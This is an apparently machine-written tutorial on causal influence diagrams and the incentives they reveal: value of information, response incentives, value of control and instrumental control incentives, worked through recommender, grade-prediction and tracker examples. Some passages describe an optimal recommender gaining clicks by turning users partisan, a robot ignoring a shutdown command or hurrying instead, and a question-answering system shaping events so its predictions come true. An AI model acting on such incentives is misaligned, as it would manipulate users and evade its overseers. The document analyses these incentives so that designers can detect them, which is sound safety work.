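# Instrumental control incentives in causal influence diagrams

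## What a causal influence diagram represents

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent an agent's decision, the objective the agent maximises and the parts of the environment that connect the two, and its arrows run from cause to effect. AI safety researchers use these diagrams to work out what a system would have an incentive to do under a given objective before anyone deploys it. Given an objective and an environment, they ask what an optimal agent would benefit from knowing and what it would benefit from influencing.

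*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) opens with the video game Pong. A program that learns to win at Pong has an incentive to send the ball where the opponent cannot reach it, and therefore an incentive to learn where those places are. Both incentives follow from the scoring rule and the way the game works, so nobody has to write them into the program. Unwanted incentives can arise in the same way. For example, a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for each click may do better by changing what its users believe. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) formalizes this concern as the instrumental control incentive. Roughly, the incentive is present on a variable when an optimal agent's influence over that variable affects the agent's score.

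The analysis doesn't require knowing how the agent works internally. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) assumes only that the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. The results therefore describe an ideal optimiser, and they predict a real system's behaviour only as far as that system resembles one.

### Nodes and arrows

The recommender is a running example in *Agent Incentives*. Its designers want posts that suit each user's interests. They do not want polarising posts that make the user's clicks easier to predict. The diagram has five nodes:

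| Node | Kind | Arrows into it come from |
|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | other | nothing |
| Model of the user's opinions | other | original opinions |
| Posts to show | decision | model of the user's opinions |
| Influenced opinions | other | original opinions, posts |
| Clicks | utility | posts, influenced opinions |

A decision node represents a choice the agent makes. A utility node represents a number the agent tries to make large. If a diagram has several utility nodes, the agent maximises their sum. No arrows leave a utility node. The remaining nodes represent facts about the environment, some of which the agent may never see.

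An arrow from a variable into the decision means that the agent observes that variable before it chooses. The recommender observes its model of the user but not the user's opinions directly. All other arrows represent direct causal effects.

A node's parents are the nodes with an arrow directly into it, and its descendants are the nodes reachable from it by following arrows forwards. A directed path is a chain of arrows that all point the same way, such as the one from posts through influenced opinions to clicks. Influence travels only forwards along such paths, but information can also travel backwards. For example, the recommender's model provides some information about the user's original opinions, although the arrow runs from the opinions to the model.

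A CID has no cycles, meaning that no directed path returns to its starting point. The user's opinions therefore appear as two nodes, one for before the user sees the posts and one for afterwards, when they may have changed. A single node would have to be both a cause and an effect of the same decision.

The 2021 results cover only diagrams with one decision, but that decision can be the choice of a whole strategy for acting over many time steps. Ordinary supervised learning, where a system predicts labels for data, also fits this format.

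### Functions, policies and interventions

The diagram records that posts can affect opinions. It leaves open how strongly, and in which direction. A structural causal influence model (SCIM, pronounced "skim") adds that detail. In the definition that Everitt and colleagues give, it has four parts, $\mathcal{M} = \langle \mathcal{G}, \mathcal{E}, F, P \rangle$:

- $\mathcal{G}$ is the CID. Each node has a finite set of possible values, and the values of utility nodes are real numbers.
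- $\mathcal{E}$ is a set of unmodelled causes, one for each node, which stand for whatever the diagram leaves out.
- $F$ contains a function for every node except the decision. The function computes the node's value from its parents and its unmodelled cause.
- $P$ is a probability distribution over the unmodelled causes, which are independent of one another.

All the randomness comes from the unmodelled causes $\mathcal{E}$. Their values determine every other variable once the decision has a function, which a policy $\pi$ provides. The policy maps what the agent observes to a choice, and it may also use the decision's own unmodelled cause, which lets the agent choose at random. Given a policy, every variable has a probability distribution, so one can compute the expected utility $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}]$, where $\mathcal{U}$ is the sum of the utility nodes. An optimal policy is any policy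 that maximizes this expected utility.

Suppose, for example, that three users in ten start out partisan and the rest calm, for reasons outside the diagram, and that the recommender's model of each user is always right. Each post is either political or apolitical, and a political post turns any calm user partisan. A partisan user clicks twice on a political post, while a user who stayed calm would ignore it. Everyone clicks once on an apolitical post. Showing everyone apolitical posts then earns 1 click per user. Matching posts to users' original opinions earns 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.3. Showing everyone political posts earns 2, and this policy is optimal because it turns the calm users partisan.

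An intervention, written do(*X* = *x*), replaces the function for *X* with the constant *x* and leaves every other function unchanged, including the policy. In this example, do(influenced opinions = calm) doesn't affect original opinions, because they lie upstream. The recommender keeps showing political posts, because its policy is fixed, and clicks fall from 2 to 0. A recommender trained afresh on permanently calm users would switch to apolitical posts and get 1 click, but that calculation changes the policy as well as the function for influenced opinions.

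Conditional probabilities, the more usual way to fill in a diagram, would have been enough for everything described so far. Functions are needed to answer questions about what would have happened in the very same case had one thing been different. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) illustrates the difference with two models of a sprinkler and a lawn. In the first model, nine lawns in ten thrive only with water and the tenth thrives only without it. In the second, eight in ten thrive only with water, one thrives regardless and one never does. (The thesis prints 90, 5 and 5 per cent for the second model, which does not quite match the first, so the figures here are 80, 10 and 10.) In both models a watered lawn has a 90% chance of being healthy and a dry one a 10% chance, so no experiment with the sprinkler could tell the models apart. But they differ on whether a healthy,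 watered lawn would also have been healthy dry. The probability is zero in the first model and one in nine in the second. The definition of the instrumental control incentive involves a comparison of this kind, between what the agent's decision brought about and what would have followed had one variable behaved as if the decision were different.

### What the graph alone can rule out

If we change one function in the recommender example so that posts no longer affect opinions, each user's influenced opinions equal the original ones. The graph stays the same, because an arrow permits a dependence without requiring one, but the optimal policy changes. Showing everyone political posts now yields only 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 clicks, so matching, which still yields 1.3, becomes optimal. The recommender can no longer gain clicks by influencing users' opinions.

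One graph fits many models, and the agent's incentives can differ between them. The theory therefore defines a CID as *admitting* an incentive on a variable if at least one SCIM with that graph has the incentive. The recommender's diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on influenced opinions because the first set of numbers produces one, even though the second does not.

Missing paths support firmer conclusions than present ones. No directed path leads from posts to original opinions, so the recommender cannot alter those opinions, or gain clicks by doing so, whatever functions and probabilities the model uses. A designer can conclude this without measuring anything about users. A path that is present shows only that the incentive is possible, and the designer still has to find out whether the actual system has it.

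A graphical criterion is a rule for drawing such conclusions from the graph. It is sound if, whenever it rules out an incentive, no model with that graph has the incentive. It is complete if, whenever it does not rule out an incentive, at least one model with that graph has it. A criterion needs both properties to be useful, since a rule that excluded nothing would be sound and one that excluded everything would be complete.

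Soundness and completeness also require different proofs. Soundness is a claim about every model, so its proof has to rely on the graph's structure. To prove completeness, one constructs a model with the incentive for each graph that passes the test. That model can be quite artificial, with variables that only copy their neighbours. A completeness theorem therefore guarantees that no test based only on the graph can be sharper, but it doesn't estimate how often the incentive occurs in practice.

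### Why every arrow has to be causal

Influence diagrams were in use before they were applied to incentives, and in their ordinary form only the effects of decisions need to be causal. This is enough for comparing policies, which requires only the probability of each outcome under each policy, but not for analysing incentives. In an appendix, Everitt and colleagues give pairs of diagrams that have the same outcome probabilities under every policy but different incentives.

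In their first pair, a variable *X* affects utility, but the rival diagram omits the arrow from *X* to utility. In the recommender example, suppose that users' opinions always match the posts they are shown, and that clicks depend on opinions alone. The true graph runs from posts to opinions to clicks. The rival has one arrow from posts to opinions and another from posts straight to clicks. Since posts and opinions always match, either graph can reproduce the same statistics under any policy. But if an intervention holds opinions fixed, clicks stop depending on posts in the true graph and still depend on them in the rival. The true graph therefore admits an instrumental control incentive on opinions, and the rival does not. An analyst who relied on the rival would wrongly conclude that the recommender had no incentive to influence opinions, even though posts affect clicks only through them.

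We can't detect the missing arrow from data because posts and opinions agree perfectly. If opinions also varied for reasons other than the posts, clicks would vary with opinions even among users who saw identical posts, and data could distinguish these two graphs.

The diagrams in the second pair differ in the direction of one arrow between two variables that the decision does not affect. Suppose again that the recommender's model of the user always matches the user's original opinions. An arrow from the model to the opinions then fits the statistics as well as the correct arrow from the opinions to the model. With the correct arrow, intervening on the original opinions changes the model and may thereby change the posts, but with the arrow reversed, it does not affect the posts. The reversed diagram therefore does not show a possible response incentive on the original opinions. A variable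 has a response incentive if every optimal policy changes its decision under some intervention on that variable.

All four diagrams meet the weaker causal condition of the older literature, so Everitt and colleagues also require every arrow, both upstream and downstream of the decision, to reflect the causal structure of the environment. Work from the Causal Incentives Working Group, which includes several of the same people, supports this requirement. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues report that some incentives can be inferred only from a causal model, so a full analysis needs one.

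### Origins of the framework

Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, where they were meant to help people make hard choices. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date them to the mid-1970s and describe them as a replacement for decision trees, which were awkward to work with and give every sequence of choices and chance events its own branch. Later safety work instead used the diagrams to predict what a trained system will do. The SCIM, the model underlying a causal influence diagram, is a formal version of the "functional influence diagram" that the statistician Philip Dawid proposed in 2002, which uses functions in place of conditional probabilities.

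The 2019 preprint, from DeepMind, used conditional probabilities and gave graphical criteria for value of information and value of control, which it called observation incentives and intervention incentives. The 2020 preprint introduced the SCIM and two narrower concepts that exclude anything the agent cannot respond to or bring about. *Agent Incentives*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2021, combined the two preprints. It returned to the established names for the first pair of concepts and renamed the 2020 preprint's control incentive an instrumental control incentive.

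Carey's thesis contains a longer version of the AAAI paper. It extends the definitions from single variables to sets of variables, compares instrumental control incentives with formal accounts of intention, and adds impact incentives, which also cover side effects. In June 2025, Carey, Langlois, van Merwijk, Legg and Everitt released a journal-length revision, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*.

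## When an optimal agent gains from observing a variable

A player gets a utility of 1 for calling a fair coin correctly and 0 otherwise. Without seeing the coin, the player is right half the time, so the highest expected utility is 0.5. If the player sees the coin before calling it, the highest expected utility is 1. The difference of 0.5 is the coin's value of information. Carey uses this game to introduce the concept, which has been part of decision analysis since the 1960s.

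In general, the value of information of a variable $X$ for a decision $D$ is

$$\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}^{\mathcal{M}_{X \to D}}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}] \; - \; \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}^{\mathcal{M}_{X \not\to D}}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}]$$

The two models are identical except that the agent observes $X$ in only one of them, and each has its own optimal policy. Observing more never lowers the expected utility a lone agent can attain, because the agent can ignore what it sees. An observation the agent already has is *material* if its value of information is positive, meaning that removing it would lower the attainable expected utility.

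The definition excludes all variables downstream of the decision. For example, a recommender cannot observe a user's clicks before choosing the posts, and an arrow from clicks to posts would create a cycle.

Value of information also matters for variables that the agent does not observe. In their 2019 preprint, Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent may partly infer such a variable from what it does observe. It may also find an unmodeled way to observe the variable, like a poker player who peeks at an opponent's cards.

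### Open and closed paths

Whether one variable carries information about another depends on what the agent already knows. A test called d-separation settles this from the graph. It considers every path between the two variables, whichever way the arrows point, and checks each node along the way. Three patterns are possible:

- A chain, *A* → *B* → *C*, is open unless *B* is known. Physical activity affects a fitness tracker's step count, and the tracker estimates walking distance from the step count. Anyone who knows the step count learns nothing more about activity from the distance estimate.
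- A fork, *A* ← *B* → *C*, is also open unless *B* is known. Physical activity raises both the step count and the user's fitness, so the step count carries information about fitness. It carries none for someone who already knows the activity.
- A collider, *A* → *B* ← *C*, is closed unless *B* or one of its descendants is known. A burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm. The two are unrelated, but once the alarm rings, news of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely. A call from the security company, which the alarm triggers, has the same effect.

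A path is open if it is open at every node between its ends, and closed otherwise. Two variables are d-separated, given what is known, if every path between them is closed. In that case, they are independent, given what is known, in every model with that graph. If any path between them is open, they are dependent, given what is known, in at least one such model.

### Testing an observation by hand

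To test an observation $X$, let $\mathbf{Z}$ be all the agent's other observations and $\mathbf{U}^D$ the utility nodes downstream of the decision. Then $X$ is *nonrequisite* when

$$\mathbf{U}^D \perp X \mid \{D\} \cup \mathbf{Z}$$

where $\perp$ stands for d-separation. In words, $X$ carries no information about any utility the agent can affect, given the decision and the other observations. All other observations are requisite. Everitt and colleagues proved that a graph with one decision admits positive value of information for $X$ exactly when $X$ is requisite in the graph with the arrow $X \to D$ added.

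The criterion is sound because, if $X$ is nonrequisite, the expected utility of each choice is the same whatever value $X$ takes, so the agent can choose equally well without observing it. This argument relies only on the probabilities, so the arrows don't have to be causal.

The 2019 preprint gives a procedure for applying the test with a pencil, based on an older algorithm called Bayes ball:

1. Check that $X$ is not downstream of $D$. Mark $D$ and all its observations except $X$.
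2. Follow the arrows forwards from $D$ to a utility node. If there is none, no observation has any value.
3. From the utility node, walk backwards against the arrows. At any unmarked node you may turn and walk forwards.
4. If you reach a marked node while walking forwards, turn and walk backwards again. If you reach one while walking backwards, stop.
5. If some walk from some utility node downstream of $D$ reaches $X$, the graph admits positive value of information for $X$.

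The other running example in *Agent Incentives* is a university that uses a model to predict the grades of new students. The model's inputs are each student's high school and gender. Race affects which high school a student attends, the high school affects the student's education, and education affects the grade. Gender is assumed to have no effect on any of these. The utility is the accuracy of the prediction, so it depends on the actual grade and the predicted grade.

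When gender and the predicted grade are marked, a walk from accuracy back through grade and education reaches high school, so high school is requisite. When high school and the predicted grade are marked, the same walk stops at high school and the only other route out of accuracy stops at the predicted grade, so gender is nonrequisite. Race is nonrequisite for the same reason, so a predictor that sees the high school gains nothing from also seeing race, whatever the probabilities.

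### Why completeness needed its own proof

Several researchers had proved the criterion sound by 2001. Completeness is harder to prove, because an open path guarantees only that $X$ and utility are dependent in some model, and they can be dependent even when observing $X$ doesn't help the agent. Suppose an agent earns 1 for choosing tea and 0 for choosing coffee, plus a bonus of 5 if a coin lands heads, whichever drink it chooses. Utility depends heavily on the coin, but the agent should choose tea however the coin lands.

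Everitt and colleagues therefore construct a model in which the observation changes the best choice, using a directed path from the decision to a utility node and an open path from $X$ to the same node. If the open path has no colliders, the construction is the coin game. One variable on the path is a fair coin, $X$ and the utility node both receive its value, and the agent earns 1 for matching it. Observing $X$ raises the agent's expected utility by 0.5.

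When the path contains a collider, the construction uses a technique from cryptography. Suppose the path is *X* → *O* ← *Q* → *U*, and the agent observes both *X* and *O*. Let *X* and *Q* be independent fair coins, let *O* be 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise, and let the agent receive a utility of 1 for matching *Q* and 0 otherwise. Neither *X* nor *O* alone gives any information about *Q*, but together they determine it. Without *X* the agent can only guess, so observing *X* again raises expected utility by 0.5.

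Nielsen and Jensen attempted a completeness proof in 1999. Their criterion conditions on all the agent's observations, including the one under test, so taken literally it would never find an observation requisite, not even the high school in the grade example. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, identify a more important flaw, which is that the proof assumes an open path implies positive value of information. The tea drinker's coin shows why this assumption needs an argument.

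### Response incentives

An optimal agent can ignore its nonrequisite observations without losing expected utility. It can do this by fixing one possible value for each and acting as if it always saw those values. Removing the arrows into the decision from all nonrequisite observations gives the graph's *minimal reduction*, which makes optimal policies easier to find. With one yes-or-no observation and one yes-or-no decision, there are four deterministic policies, but only two if the agent can ignore the observation.

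Removing all these arrows at once is safe because the graphical test keeps duplicated information that matters. If an agent sees two exact copies of a signal, each is useless given the other, but losing both would lower expected utility. Both copies are requisite under the test, because an open path runs from each copy through their common source to utility.

The minimal reduction also shows which variables an optimal decision may depend on, including variables the agent never sees. A variable $X$ has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy *responds* to it, meaning that some intervention on $X$ changes the decision. A graph with one decision $D$ admits a response incentive on $X$ exactly when its minimal reduction has a directed path from $X$ to $D$. Without such a path, some optimal policy ignores nonrequisite observations, so it cannot respond to $X$. For the converse, Everitt and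 colleagues construct a model in which the path carries useful information to the decision.

The grade predictor, with invented numbers, is an example of how response incentives differ from value of information. Suppose students are split equally between two races, and every school is either good or bad. Of the students of one race, 90% attend good schools, while 90% of the other attend bad ones. A student gets a high grade with probability 0.8 after attending a good school and 0.2 after attending a bad one.

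A predictor that sees the school can predict high grades for students from good schools and low grades for the rest, and be right 80% of the time. If it sees neither school nor race, it can do no better than 50%. If it saw race but not school, it could predict high grades for students of the race that mostly attends good schools, and its accuracy would be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

| | School observed | School hidden |
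|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Best accuracy if race is observed too | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Value of information of race | 0 | 0.24 |
| Response incentive on race | yes | no |

When the predictor sees the school, race has no value of information, but every optimal policy still responds to race. Changing students' race would change which school some of them attend, and therefore their predicted grades. How many predictions would change depends on the functions in the model and can't be determined from the 90% match rate alone, as with the sprinkler and the lawn.

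When the school is hidden, the predictor would gain from observing race but cannot respond to it, because no directed path leads from race to the prediction.

### Fairness and shutdown commands

A decision is counterfactually fair with respect to a sensitive attribute, such as race, if changing the attribute would not have changed the decision. In the definition by Kusner and colleagues (2017), a policy is fair with respect to an attribute $A$ if

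$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(D_{a'} = d \mid \mathbf{pa}^D, a) = \Pr\nolimits_\pi(D = d \mid \mathbf{pa}^D, a)$$

for every decision $d$, every set of observations $\mathbf{pa}^D$ that can occur with $a$, and every alternative value $a'$. Here $D_{a'}$ is the decision the policy would have made for the same person if the attribute had been $a'$. Everitt and colleagues proved that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair exactly when there is a response incentive on the attribute.

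In the grade example, a predictor could be unfair with respect to either race or gender, because both have a directed path to the prediction. Only the path from race remains in the minimal reduction, so only unfairness with respect to race can be incentivised. Hiding the high school from the predictor removes that incentive, but with the invented numbers it also cuts accuracy from 0.8 to 0.5. Race still has value of information, so the incentive can return if the predictor gains access to something else that correlates with race.

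The absence of a response incentive guarantees only that at least one optimal policy does not respond to the attribute. Other optimal policies may still respond to it. In the example, every policy is right half the time when the school is hidden, so a policy that predicts high grades for men and low grades for women is optimal even though it is unfair. The training objective does not favor fairer policies over this one.

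Value of information can distinguish cases that a response incentive does not. At the University of California, Berkeley, men once had a higher admission rate than women because women applied to more competitive departments. The 2019 preprint describes two hypothetical universities that both consider which department an applicant chose. One wants the right number of students in each department, while the other uses department as a proxy to skew its student body by gender. Gender affects admissions through department choice at both, but only the second university may gain from learning an applicant's gender. An outsider would struggle to tell which objective a university has, but the developers of a machine learning system know what objective they gave it.

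Designers want a system to respond to shutdown commands. Suppose a robot's reward depends only on how many boxes it moves, and a shutdown command carries no information about that reward. The command is nonrequisite, so some optimal policies ignore it. A directed path from the command to the decision in the minimal reduction is necessary for a response incentive, but it does not ensure the right response. For example, the robot could respond to the command by hurrying to finish its work. Everitt, Fox and colleagues list this as a limitation of graphical analysis, which can only distinguish some response from none.

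### Several decisions

Many AI systems make a series of decisions, and how much an agent gains from an observation at one decision can depend on how it uses observations at the others. Van Merwijk and colleagues extended the criterion to *soluble* diagrams, in which the decisions can be ordered so that the best rule for each one doesn't depend on the rules followed for earlier ones. One can then find an optimal policy by working backwards from the last decision. A diagram is soluble if the agent remembers all its past decisions and observations, and it can still be soluble if the agent forgets only things that no longer matter.

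The test removes nonrequisite arrows one at a time and rechecks the remaining arrows after each removal, because removing one arrow can make another nonrequisite. The order of removal does not affect the final graph. An observation that is not itself a decision has positive value in some model exactly when its arrow remains in that graph.

The single-decision proof does not carry over to diagrams with several decisions. Suppose an agent observes a coin flip before both an early and a late decision, and gets utility for matching the late decision to the coin. It can copy the coin at the late decision, so it gains nothing from observing the coin at the early one. Van Merwijk and colleagues solve this by adding a second task. Two hidden bits are drawn at random, and the early decision selects which one the agent observes before the late decision. The agent must then name a position, first or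 second, and state the bit there. It gets 1 unit of utility if the bit is correct and another if the position matches the coin. The agent can guarantee 2 units only if its early decision selects the position that matches the coin, so it must observe the coin before making that decision. Otherwise, its best expected utility is 1.75.

Their result also covers a robot that sees a human's suggested action before it takes each of its own. The suggestion can have positive value of information because it may contain information about the reward. This gives the robot a reason to take account of human instructions, at least while it can learn something new from them.

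The theorem excludes the value of remembering a past decision, because the test can fail in that case. Suppose that two decisions jointly determine utility and the later one observes the earlier. The arrow between them remains, but the agent can choose the best pair in advance, so it doesn't need to observe the earlier decision when making the later one. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more general version of this idea, in which an agent treats an observation as fixed and loses no expected utility by no longer observing it.

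An agent can benefit from remembering an earlier decision when that decision conveys information. In *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) consider an agent that observes a coin before its first decision and only that first decision before its second. The agent earns 1 if its second decision matches the coin. It can always succeed by copying the coin and then copying its first decision, but if it cannot observe the first decision when making the second, it succeeds only half the time. This diagram is insoluble because the agent cannot interpret the first decision without knowing whether the rule behind it was to copy the coin or to reverse it.

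No one has proved that any criterion is complete for insoluble diagrams. The strongest known test, published by Lee and Bareinboim in 2020, is sound, but it may fail to rule out some observations that are useless in every model. Carey and colleagues proved that one of its conditions is necessary for a broad class of graphs, including the one with the relayed coin. Their method of constructing models fails for the remaining conditions. In their example, two other decisions can encode an observation in their choices, so the decision under test recovers it without observing it directly.

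## When an optimal agent has an incentive to control a variable

The value of control of a variable is the gain in attainable expected utility if the agent could also set how that variable behaves. Shachter and Heckerman, two decision analysts whom Everitt and colleagues quote in their 2019 preprint, describe it as the most a decision maker should pay "a hypothetical wizard" for that control. For a variable $X$ it is

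$$\max_{\pi,\, g^X} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}_{g^X}] \; - \; \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}]$$

Here $g^X$ is a new function for $X$, and $\mathcal{U}_{g^X}$ is the utility in the model with that function in place. Like the old function, the new one can depend only on $X$'s parents and its unmodelled cause. The agent chooses the function and the policy together. The value of control is never negative, because the agent could always keep the old function. When it is positive, the agent has an "intervention incentive" on $X$, in the terminology of the 2019 preprint.

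Choosing a function to set a variable gives an agent more power than fixing the variable at one value. Suppose a system recommends a daily calorie intake to maximise a user's fitness, and its only information about the user's physical activity is the step count from a fitness tracker. Fixing the step count at a constant would not help the system, because the count would no longer carry any information. Setting the count with a function that tracks the user's activity more accurately would allow better recommendations.

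### Direct control and better information

In a graph with one decision, $X$ can have positive value of control if and only if the minimal reduction has a directed path from $X$ to a utility node. The minimal reduction is the graph without the arrows into the decision from nonrequisite observations, which an optimal agent can ignore. Shachter showed in 1986 that $X$ needs a directed path to utility, and the 2019 preprint sharpened this by excluding paths that use the removed arrows.

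If the path avoids the decision, the agent would gain from controlling $X$ directly. For example, more physical activity makes the user fitter, whatever the system recommends. If the path runs through the decision, controlling $X$ can give the agent better information. For example, upgrading the tracker's firmware would improve the recommendation by making the step count more accurate. A walking distance that the tracker estimates from the step count is nonrequisite, so it has no value of control even if the system observes it.

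Value of control and value of information often go together, but a variable can have one without the other. Dirty gym clothes are evidence of exercise, so the system might gain from observing them, but dirtying them some other way would not improve anyone's fitness. Conversely, a system with a full description of the firmware gains nothing from learning about the firmware's designer, although a better designer might have produced a better tracker.

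To see why the criterion is sound, suppose the minimal reduction has no directed path from $X$ to utility. If the agent replaces the function for $X$ with any other, the new model has the same graph, so it has an optimal policy that ignores the nonrequisite observations. Under that policy, $X$ has no effect on utility. The policy would therefore achieve the same expected utility with the original function, so the agent gains nothing by controlling $X$.

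To prove that the criterion is complete, Everitt and colleagues construct a model for each kind of path. If the path avoids the decision, they let $X$ be 0, let every later variable on the path copy the one before it, and set everything else to 0. Changing $X$ to 1 then raises utility from 0 to 1. If the path runs through the decision, $X$ can control whether the agent sees a useful signal. In the simplest case, a fair coin $S$ is worth 1 or −1, the agent observes $X \times S$, and its utility is $D \times S$. If $X = 0$, the agent always observes 0, so no policy has an expected utility above 0. If $X = 1$, the agent sees the coin and can always get a utility of 1.

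### Value without ability

A chess program would benefit from its opponent resigning immediately, even if it could not cause this. Carey and colleagues use this example in their 2020 preprint to show that intervention incentives overstate the incentives that shape an agent's behaviour.

The recommender example has the same problem. Its minimal reduction is the whole graph, and every non-decision node has a directed path to clicks. The graph therefore admits positive value of control even for users' original opinions, which no post can change. In the version where posts have no effect on opinions, the best policy gets 1.3 clicks per user. If the recommender could make every user partisan from the start, it would get 2, so the value of control of original opinions is 0.7. We can't infer from this which posts the recommender will show.

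Everitt and colleagues anticipated part of this objection in the 2019 preprint. They chose the word "intervention" because it suggests a change from outside the model, and they read an intervention incentive as a sign of an instrumental goal only for variables downstream of a decision. They also argue that the other variables matter because a diagram may leave out some of the agent's abilities. For example, the right sequence of moves in *Super Mario World* can make the game run arbitrary code, and a diagram of the game would probably omit this route to a high score. Value of control shows designers which variables an agent would gain from influencing if it found such a route, and so which parts of a system need protection.

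### Isolating the effect through one variable

To predict behaviour, we need to ask both whether an agent can influence $X$ and whether that influence affects its utility. Giving the agent full control of $X$ would not answer this, since that would measure value of control again. The instrumental control incentive (ICI) instead uses a nested counterfactual, written $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$. This is the utility that would result if the agent made its actual decision but $X$ took the value it would have had under another decision $d$. For a given policy and given values $\varepsilon$ of the unmodelled causes, it takes three steps to compute:

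1. Set the decision to $d$ and work out the value that $X$ would take. Call it $x$.
2. Go back to the decision that the policy actually makes.
3. Set $X$ to $x$, recompute everything downstream of $X$, and add up the utility nodes.

Carey and colleagues illustrate this with a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. Doing so affects students' test results directly, because they can watch the recording, and also through attendance. If the lecturer does not put the lecture online, the nested counterfactual is the test result with the lecture still offline but attendance as it would have been with the lecture online.

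The first recommender example shows how this differs from an ordinary intervention. The optimal policy shows everyone political posts and earns 2 clicks per user. If users still saw those posts but had the opinions they would have had after an apolitical post, the three in ten who start out partisan would still click twice and the calm ones would ignore the posts, for an average of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 clicks. The intervention do(influenced opinions = calm) gave 0 because it made the partisan users calm as well.

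In Everitt and colleagues' definition, $X$ has an instrumental control incentive in a decision context $\mathbf{pa}^D$, meaning a particular set of observations, if every optimal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D]$$

In the example, the recommender has the incentive when it observes that a user is calm, because the two sides are then 2 and 0, but not when the user is already partisan, because both sides are then 2.

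*Incentives from a causal perspective* (Everitt et al.) explains the definition using two copies of the decision. One copy affects the world only through $X$, and the other affects it in every other way. There is an incentive to control $X$ if the first copy affects utility. Statisticians who study mediation call the difference between the two sides of the definition a natural indirect effect, which here is the effect of the decision on utility through $X$.

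The 2021 definition doesn't specify which $d$ it refers to. If the two sides had to differ for every $d$, there would never be an incentive to control any variable. This is because there is always a deterministic optimal policy, and when $d$ is the choice that policy actually makes, $X$ keeps its actual value and the two sides are equal. The 2020 preprint explicitly requires that, for each optimal policy, the two sides differ for at least one alternative decision $d$ in at least one context that can occur. This is also the natural way to read the 2021 definition, except that it uses the same context for all optimal policies.

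### The criterion and its proof

A graph with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ exactly when it has a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through or ends at $X$. This test doesn't require finding the minimal reduction first, because the reduction removes only arrows into the decision, and a path that starts at the decision can't return to it.

In the recommender's graph, only influenced opinions and clicks meet this condition. In the grade predictor's graph, only accuracy can have the incentive, because the prediction affects nothing else. With the invented numbers, the predictor is right 80% of the time, and it would always be right if it could make every student's grade high. The actual grade therefore has a value of control of 0.2, but no instrumental control incentive.

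That conclusion depends on the prediction having no effect on the grade. The 2019 preprint describes a question-answering system whose reward depends on whether its answers turn out correct. If such a system is widely trusted and predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may lose confidence and the company may fail. A directed path then runs from the answer through the state of the world to the reward, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on the state of the world.

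The soundness proof has two cases. If no directed path leads from the decision through $X$ to utility, then either the decision has no directed path to $X$ or $X$ has no directed path to utility, because otherwise the two paths would combine into a directed path through $X$.

- If the decision has no path to $X$, then $X$ would take the same value under any $d$. Setting $X$ to the value it already has changes nothing, so $\mathcal{U}_{X_d} = \mathcal{U}$.
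- If $X$ has no path to utility, then setting $X$ to any value leaves utility unchanged, so again $\mathcal{U}_{X_d} = \mathcal{U}$.

The equality holds for every setting of the unmodelled causes, so it also holds on average, in every context and for every $d$. It holds even if the policy isn't optimal, so a poorly trained agent's decision can't affect utility through $X$ either.

To prove completeness, take any directed path from the decision $D$ through $X$ to a utility node $U$. Let $D$ be 0 or 1, let each later variable on the path copy the one before it, and set every variable off the path to 0. Then $U = D$, so the only optimal policy always chooses 1 and gets utility 1. Under $d = 0$, $X$ would be 0. Setting $X$ to 0 while keeping the decision at 1 makes every later variable on the path 0, so $\mathcal{U}_{X_0} = 0$ instead of 1. Therefore $X$ has an instrumental control incentive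 in this model.

Carey extends the definition and the theorem to sets of variables. A graph admits the incentive on a set exactly when a suitable path passes through at least one member. The extension matters when a change in any one of several variables is enough to produce the same effect. Suppose a political post makes a user both angrier and more partisan, and the user clicks if either change occurs. Undoing only one change would not affect clicks, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on either variable alone. It does have one on the pair, because undoing both changes would affect clicks.

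### Three recommenders

A simplified recommender shows what the definition implies in particular models. All the numbers are invented. The recommender shows either a political post ($D = 1$) or an apolitical one ($D = 0$), and the user's opinion afterwards simply follows the post, so $O = D$. Expected clicks are

$$U = 0.3 + aO + bD$$

where $a$ is the effect of the changed opinion on clicks and $b$ is the direct effect of the post. An apolitical post always earns 0.3. In the three cases below, a political post earns more than that, so $D = 1$ is the only optimal decision.

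| | $a = 0.4$, $b = -0.1$ | $a = 0.4$, $b = 0.1$ | $a = -0.2$, $b = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks from a political post, $U$ | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Clicks if the opinion stayed as after an apolitical post, $U_{O_0}$ | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Most clicks if the recommender could also set the opinion | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Value of control of the opinion | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Instrumental control incentive on the opinion | yes | yes | yes |

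With $a = 0.4$ and $b = -0.1$, the user finds political posts less appealing but clicks more once their opinion has changed. The recommender shows the political post only because of its effect on opinion. Without that effect, the political post would yield 0.2 and the apolitical one would be better. The value of control is positive because the recommender would do even better if it could change the opinion without showing the political post.

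With $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.1$, the political post is better on both counts. Its effect on opinion accounts for half of the 0.8 clicks, so there is an instrumental control incentive. But the value of control is zero, because the best decision already moves the opinion to the value that earns the most clicks. The value of control is also zero for the recommender with three partisan users in ten, because it already earns the maximum of 2 clicks from every user.

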